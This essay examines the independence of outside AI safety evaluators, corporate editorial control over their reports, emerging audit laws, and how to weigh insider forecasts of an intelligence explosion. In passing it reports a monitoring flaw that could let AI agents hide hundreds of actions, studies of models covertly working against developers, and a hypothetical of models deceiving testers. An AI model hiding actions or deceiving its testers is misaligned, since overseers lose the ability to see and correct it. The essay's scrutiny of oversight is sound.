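OpenAI published its own principles a few days after the letter. Under these principles, companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, and assessors should control their findings while companies protect sensitive information. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles also give companies time to fix problems before publication. Delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but the case for it is much weaker when the finding is that a company's models are advancing faster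 than it has admitted.

### The dispute over editorial control

In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on. Reuters had also seen a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

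Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides built a working relationship.

The exception for newcomers matters because an approval right gives a company the most power over an evaluator that has no reputation to protect it and most needs to be invited back. The exception also gives established evaluators such as METR an advantage that new ones can earn only by working with Anthropic first. If Anthropic counted Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, as new, Faculty would have had less freedom than Amodei had promised.

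OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. METR's work in 2026 shows that OpenAI's earlier practice was stricter. The table draws on METR's notes about its Frontier Risk Report and about GPT-5.6 Sol, and on CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

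| METR's work | What the companies controlled |
|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report on four companies | Which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but not the rest of the text |
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post |
| Review of OpenAI's monitoring system with Redwood, July and August | OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact without METR being free to say so |

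The terms of the monitoring review are the most worrying, because readers can't adjust for cuts they don't know about. The summary did report serious flaws, including one that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

Protecting trade secrets is a legitimate reason for redaction, but one person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that these secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. They can also overlap with the information needed to judge progress. For example, how much a new training method improved an unreleased model is a valuable secret, but it is also some of the best evidence of how fast the company is progressing. Even a company that honestly follows a rule allowing redactions only for real secrets may therefore remove the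 most important evidence.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the staff it may talk to |
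| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The terms differ a good deal. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. According to the terms quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

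Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This would apply, for example, if an OpenAI engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined. The condition protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it makes access to records more important, because without them Apollo may be unable to confirm what it has heard.

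Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, without payment but with free computing power. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce controls its report, subject to redactions, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version.

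The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could still mislead the public. Suppose a released model deceives its testers in 2% of trials and a newer internal model does so in 30%. Transluce could publish only the 2% figure. The board's committee would see both, so the finding might still influence OpenAI's decisions, but a reader trying to judge where AI was heading would see only the older model's result.

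Goodfire has the most complicated ties. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, as Bak-Coleman points out, and may still hold a stake. According to a report that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the offer down. It therefore has possible reasons to favour either company. Since Goodfire's work is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, readers should treat what it publishes as closer to consulting than to an audit.

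Critics objected that this fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She argued that employees help assessors find what they have missed. thezvi noted that none of the four projects would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each assessor.

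OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right about the promise of access, since Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. But the new publication terms are clearly better than those of the summer's monitoring review, because Apollo and Transluce can tell readers when redactions weaken their reports. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to follow the pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

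Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before these agreements, warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. Access will be easy to judge from the first reports, since the evaluators have promised to describe it. It will be harder for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI would delay a model because of an assessor's finding.

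### What the law requires

Press accounts differ on whether outside evaluation is required, partly because some laws have passed but not yet taken effect. NPR reported in the autumn of 2026 that no law mandated third-party evaluations. Illinois had enacted one that July, but the audits it requires do not start until 2028.

According to Kalkar and colleagues, the Illinois law SB 315 will require large developers of the most advanced AI to have their catastrophic risk assessments audited every year by qualified professionals outside the company. A developer will no longer be able to avoid a critical auditor by going without an audit, though it might still look for a more lenient auditor.

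In September 2026, California adopted SB 813, which lets organisations apply to a state agency for designation as independent verification organisations. Applicants must demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. The law doesn't require AI developers to use these organisations or give them access. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

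The designation's value will depend on how the agency interprets independence. If it considers only ownership and fees, it could approve an evaluator that needs a company's permission to publish any report. Adan and colleagues' definition would require more, including the freedom to publish and the means to repeat tests and continue them over time.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but does not require outside evaluators. The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further in Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter, where signatories commit to having qualified, independent outside evaluators test a model for systemic risks in addition to the companies' own tests.

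There are two exceptions. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already met the code's conditions. It may also go ahead without them if it searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception matters in practice because there are few evaluators, and a shortage can excuse a company from an outside test.

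Under the appendix, whether evaluators are qualified depends on their expertise, their information security and their agreement to protect confidential information. Signatories must also give evaluators adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission. That last rule matters because a company that can see an evaluator's questions could train its next model to do well on them.

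Few of these laws deal with how quickly an assessment goes out of date. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the evaluator examined, and that a new version needs a new review. An audit of GPT-5.6 Sol finished in July 2026 would not have covered Astra, which came out in September, and under an annual rule the next audit might be ten months away. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require assessments every six months. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

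## How much weight to give one judgement, or a panel's

Even if an evaluator follows every rule about shares, access and redactions, a minister who reads its report still has to decide how much to believe it. That decision is harder when Ruth says AI will automate AI research within two years and an equally qualified researcher says it won't.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how someone who can't judge a question himself can reasonably trust one expert more than another. He listed five kinds of evidence:

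- the experts' arguments, including how well each answers the other's;
- how many other experts agree with each of them;
- what other experts think of their ability, which includes their degrees and jobs;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

Policymakers can find almost the same list, written as questions, in the Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy*. A listener who knows only about Ruth's shares has one of the five kinds of evidence.

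Evidence of bias is one of the easiest kinds to get, and Goldman took it seriously. He cited a review of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But he concluded only that a listener should prefer the unbiased expert when the listener has excellent evidence that the other is biased and nothing else to go on.

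Most listeners can't check the technical steps of Ruth's argument, but they can watch how she handles a critic. If she rebuts each of the critic's points and the critic never answers hers, Goldman would count this as some evidence that she knows more. He warned that quick, smooth answers may only reflect practice in debating. He did not discuss the possibility that a contract, like Ruth's with B, may forbid an expert to give her best answer, in which case her silence would look like defeat.

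Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may later become easy for anyone to check. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone in town that day will be able to see whether it happens. Ruth's forecast can't yet be checked that easily, and she has no scored record of earlier forecasts.

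A later reply to Goldman, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic about whether non-experts can reliably settle a dispute by judging the experts. But a listener can do little to assess Ruth's forecast other than judge Ruth as an expert.

### What Ruth's "yes" and "no" are worth

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will automate AI research within two years, and then asks Ruth whether it will. Because of her shares, he expects her to say "yes" rather easily. He thinks there is a 90% chance she would say it if the forecast will come true, and a 60% chance if it won't. These numbers are illustrative.

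In 1,000 hypothetical situations like this one, the forecast comes true in 400, and Ruth says "yes" in 360 of those and "no" in 40. It fails in the other 600, and she says "yes" in 360 of those and "no" in 240. She is right in half of the 720 cases where she says "yes", so her "yes" should move the listener from 40% to 50%. The forecast comes true in only 40 of the 280 cases where she says "no", so her "no" should move him down to about 14%.

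Bayes' rule gives the same result in one line:

- odds after her answer = odds before × (chance of that answer if the forecast is true ÷ chance of it if the forecast is false).

The listener starts with odds of 40 to 60, or about 0.67. A "yes" multiplies them by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and a "no" multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25.

Ruth's "yes" carries little information because she would probably have said it anyway. Her "no" goes against her financial interest, so she is unlikely to say it unless something has persuaded her. Lawyers call this a statement against interest. The table compares her with a researcher who is about as good at telling true forecasts from false ones but gains nothing from either answer, and with Ruth herself if she stood to gain from saying "no".

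| Speaker | Chance of "yes" if true / if false | Listener's estimate after "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, with an interest in "yes" | 90% / 60% | 50% | 14% |
| Researcher with no interest | 70% / 30% | 61% | 22% |
| Ruth, with an interest in "no" | 40% / 10% | 73% | 31% |

When a speaker has an interest in the answer, an answer that serves that interest is less informative, and one that goes against it is more informative. A listener who ignores Ruth altogether because of her shares would miss the answer he could learn most from.

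But he has to know which answer her interest favours. Suppose she is talking to a regulator and fears that a "yes" would bring in rules that cut the value of her shares. If the regulator assumes that she wants to say "yes", he will treat a "no" as an admission against her interest and drop to 14%, when he should be at 31%. After a "yes", he will be at 50% when he should be at 73%. If he thinks her interest is equally likely to favour either answer, a "yes" should take him to 55% and a "no" to 26%, so her answers move him less than those of the researcher with no interest.

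People who follow AI closely disagree about the direction. Kristian Kersting thinks that warnings about AI help the companies that issue them. The AI researcher David Krueger rejected a version of this view in testimony to Canadian parliamentarians (reproduced on openparliament.ca). He called it "demonstrably false" that talk of extinction is a corporate publicity stunt, because the concern is decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic. He accepted that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but thought they were mostly frightened of what they were building. Krueger is right that the companies didn't invent the warning, but they could still benefit from repeating it. A listener should therefore probably treat a company's warning more like the uncertain case than like a statement against interest.

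A concession should also make someone more credible only if they lose something by making it. If Ruth admits that A's model failed one minor test, she loses almost nothing and sounds more candid when she makes her forecast.

### Why twelve people who agree may count as one

Suppose eleven of Ruth's former colleagues also say "yes", and each of them is as likely as she is to say it in either case. If all twelve reached their answers independently, each "yes" multiplies the listener's odds by 1.5, and together they take him from 40% to 99%. If the other eleven are only repeating what Ruth told them, he should stay at the 50% that her answer alone gives him.

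Goldman illustrated this point with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru, but counting their opinions as well as his adds no evidence. Goldman showed that counting someone who agrees with the guru only some of the time also adds none, if she is just as likely to agree when he is wrong as when he is right. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

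A second opinion adds something if the person giving it might have noticed that the first one was wrong. She could have looked at separate evidence, or checked the first expert's reasons for flaws and found none. Agreement from one of Ruth's colleagues deserves a good deal of weight if he ran his own experiments at B, but very little if he only read her forecast and liked it, however distinguished he is.

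So a small group can outweigh a large one. For example, Goldman argued that creationism would not become more credible if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he thought creationists depended more on their opinion leaders.

He also considered bias shared by a whole field, which he thought mattered more than money because outsiders find it harder to see. A research community that competes for funding may habitually overstate its results to outsiders. If the AI industry has such a bias, asking more people in the industry would not reveal it.

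### A panel's error

Panels often give a number instead of a "yes" or "no". Suppose each member estimates how many years it will take AI to automate AI research, and the chair averages the answers. A standard formula gives the panel's expected error:

- mean squared error = b² + σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

Here n is the number of members, b is the bias they all share, and σ (sigma) is the typical size of each member's remaining error. The correlation between any two members' remaining errors is ρ (rho), which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they all make the same mistake.

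Suppose people inside AI companies estimate half a year too early on average (b = 0.5) but are otherwise fairly accurate (σ = 1). They see similar internal results and talk to each other, so their errors are strongly correlated (ρ = 0.5). Outsiders have no shared bias (b = 0) and think more independently (ρ = 0.2), but they know less (σ = 1.5).

| Panel | Mean squared error | Typical error (its square root) |
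|---|---|---|
| One insider | 1.25 | 1.1 years |
| One outsider | 2.25 | 1.5 years |
| Twelve insiders | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Twelve outsiders | 0.60 | 0.8 years |
| Six of each | 0.40 | 0.6 years |

With these numbers, insiders are the better choice for a single judgement or a panel of up to four, and outsiders are better for panels of five or more. Averaging removes much of the outsiders' error because they often err in different directions, but it can't remove the half-year error that all the insiders share.

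Correlation also limits what a larger panel can achieve. The effective number of independent judgements is the number of fully independent opinions that would carry as much information as the panel:

- effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Twelve insiders count as 1.8 independent judgements and twelve outsiders as 3.8. Adding more people can never raise the insiders' count above 2 or the outsiders' above 5, so even a thousand insiders would do worse than the twelve outsiders. These counts cover only the errors that averaging can reduce. They leave out the insiders' shared bias, which adds to their error.

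The mixed panel does best because it halves the insiders' bias and because the model assumes the two groups' errors are independent. That assumption is doubtful. Outsiders who estimate the pace of AI research often start from figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, so a mistake in those figures would mislead both groups. If the correlation between an insider's error and an outsider's exceeds about 0.27, the mixed panel does worse than twelve outsiders.

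The other results depend on the chosen numbers too. If the insiders' shared bias were less than about a quarter of a year, twelve insiders would narrowly beat twelve outsiders. Outsiders may have their own bias, for instance if most of them made their names as sceptics. Nobody has measured b, σ or ρ for AI experts. Measuring them would require many forecasts from the same people, with known answers and a record of the forecasters' ties.

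The formula does help an organiser choose a panel's members. If six of them own shares in A and six own shares in B, their company-specific biases should roughly cancel in the average, but their industry-wide biases won't, as with Ruth's two holdings. An organiser who wants to know the pace of the whole field needs people with no stake in any AI company, and should collect everyone's estimate before the members talk to each other.

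### Twenty-two authors on an intelligence explosion

On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026). They argue that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years. They think this could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress take months or less, but they stress that much remains uncertain.

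According to Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026), the list of authors gives the warning special weight. It includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. It also includes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. These last three signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), so they don't speak for their employers, but signing this way doesn't change where they work or what they own.

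Unlike professors, Pachocki and Clark know what their companies' unreleased models can do, and they could have objected if the paper had described those companies wrongly. Their companies are also rivals, so the paper is unlikely to be an advertisement for either one.

But a paper with 22 authors doesn't provide 22 independent judgements. Co-authors discuss a draft until everyone can accept it, and those who can't accept it leave or never join. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) instead interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Interviews can reveal disagreements that a joint paper leaves out, although people who work in the same field still influence each other.

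The authors also share much of their evidence. The paper's most striking figures, such as the 26% of Anthropic's research that Claude leads, come from the companies' own reports. The paper's sources include an Anthropic report that Clark co-wrote and an essay by Pachocki. Hinton's name on the paper doesn't make the 26% figure more reliable unless he had some way to check it.

But the university authors could examine the reasoning, and so can readers. Much of it depends on r, a measure of how much extra progress comes from extra research effort. If AI does all the research and r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. Using averages from a study of three areas of software, Chan and colleagues calculate that after about 17 months of full automation, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

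They openly acknowledge that r is uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three areas run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so only one of them excludes values below 1. The true value could be lower than the estimates because computing power grew quickly in the years the data cover, and some of the apparent software progress may have depended on that growth. It could be higher because most estimates leave out improvements companies make after a model's initial training. These details are a better guide than the authors' names to how seriously to take the five-week figure.

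Readers who want to weigh the authors' interests get less help. The version of 27 October lists affiliations and thanks people for feedback, but has no statement of interests. Four authors give a company among their affiliations: Pachocki, Clark, Horvitz and the economist Anton Korinek, who lists Anthropic as well as the University of Virginia. Two others may have ties that their affiliations don't mention:

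- Dawn Song appears only under the University of California, Berkeley. Qubit calls her a vice-president for AI research at Meta, and so does 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협*.
- Thore Graepel appears only under University College London. In June, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, listed him at Google DeepMind as well. He may have left in between, in which case his tie was at most a few months old.

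Both may have had good reasons to list only a university. But a reader who relied on the affiliations would connect the paper with three AI companies, when the right number could be five. Readers also can't tell from affiliations who owns shares. Clark, for example, holds billions of dollars in Anthropic equity.

A forecast of explosive progress may serve his interest by attracting investors, but Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments consider measures that may go against it: auditors inside AI companies, compulsory reporting and limits on how fast capabilities may grow. These measures could cost Anthropic and OpenAI a great deal, so Clark's and Pachocki's support for them is closer to a statement against interest than their forecast is. Their companies could still benefit, however, if the rules hurt rivals more. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse badly designed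 rules to slow every company except a favoured one.

Hinton made a different appeal to numbers a few days later. According to 董 in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, he wrote on 3 October that many researchers at the frontier had only recently come to believe that an intelligence explosion might happen soon. A change of mind is better evidence than a long-held belief, since companies may have hired people for beliefs they already had. But its value depends on whether each researcher saw AI do surprising work or followed colleagues who had changed their minds first.

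### More than 1,100 signatures

Two months before the paper appeared, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By 2 August, the letter had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison.

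If the signers were a panel estimating the pace of AI, the formula would shrink them drastically:

| Correlation between signers' errors | Effective number of independent judgements among 1,134 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 92 |

The comparison is rough, because the signers endorsed a text and did not give estimates. The letter's only statement about timing is that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", according to the copy reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Employees are well placed to know what their companies believe. If managers at Anthropic privately thought that automated research was decades away, some of the signers would probably know. The signatures are therefore decent evidence that the companies mean what they say in public, but much weaker evidence that the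 companies are right.

The number of signers should also be compared with the number of people who could have signed. Signers were a small minority at the four companies combined, and those who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about their careers or never opened the email. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the day of publication, shows 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. The anonymous signers may have feared repercussions, which would make their support carry more weight, but outsiders can't find out anything about their jobs or ties.

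An employee who asks for a brake on her own industry may be speaking against her interest less than she appears to, even if she owns shares. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. An employee risks less by signing a letter that her chief executive approves of. The signers also asked for a way to slow every company together, because competition makes it too costly for one to slow down alone. A joint slowdown would leave each company's position against its rivals much as it was, so it might cost shareholders little.

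Only 70 of the first-day signers left a public comment. The comments Axios quoted compare AI to a nuclear chain reaction and the Manhattan Project. They show how worried the writers are, but an outsider would learn more about the pace of AI from one engineer describing a task that took her team a month last year and that a model now finishes overnight.

Having signers from four rival companies makes it unlikely that the letter is one company's marketing, but it doesn't correct for any bias that all four share. Clark and Pachocki signed both the letter and the September paper, which Meta's chief scientist also signed, according to Fortune (2026). Because of this overlap, someone who read the letter in July and the paper in September should not count them as two separate confirmations.

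A listener who wants to know how fast AI is moving would probably learn more from one further judgement by somebody who could have found the companies wrong than from another thousand signatures. METR's October assessment of Anthropic comes closest to such a judgement, because the assessors examined internal data themselves and could have reported that there was no acceleration.
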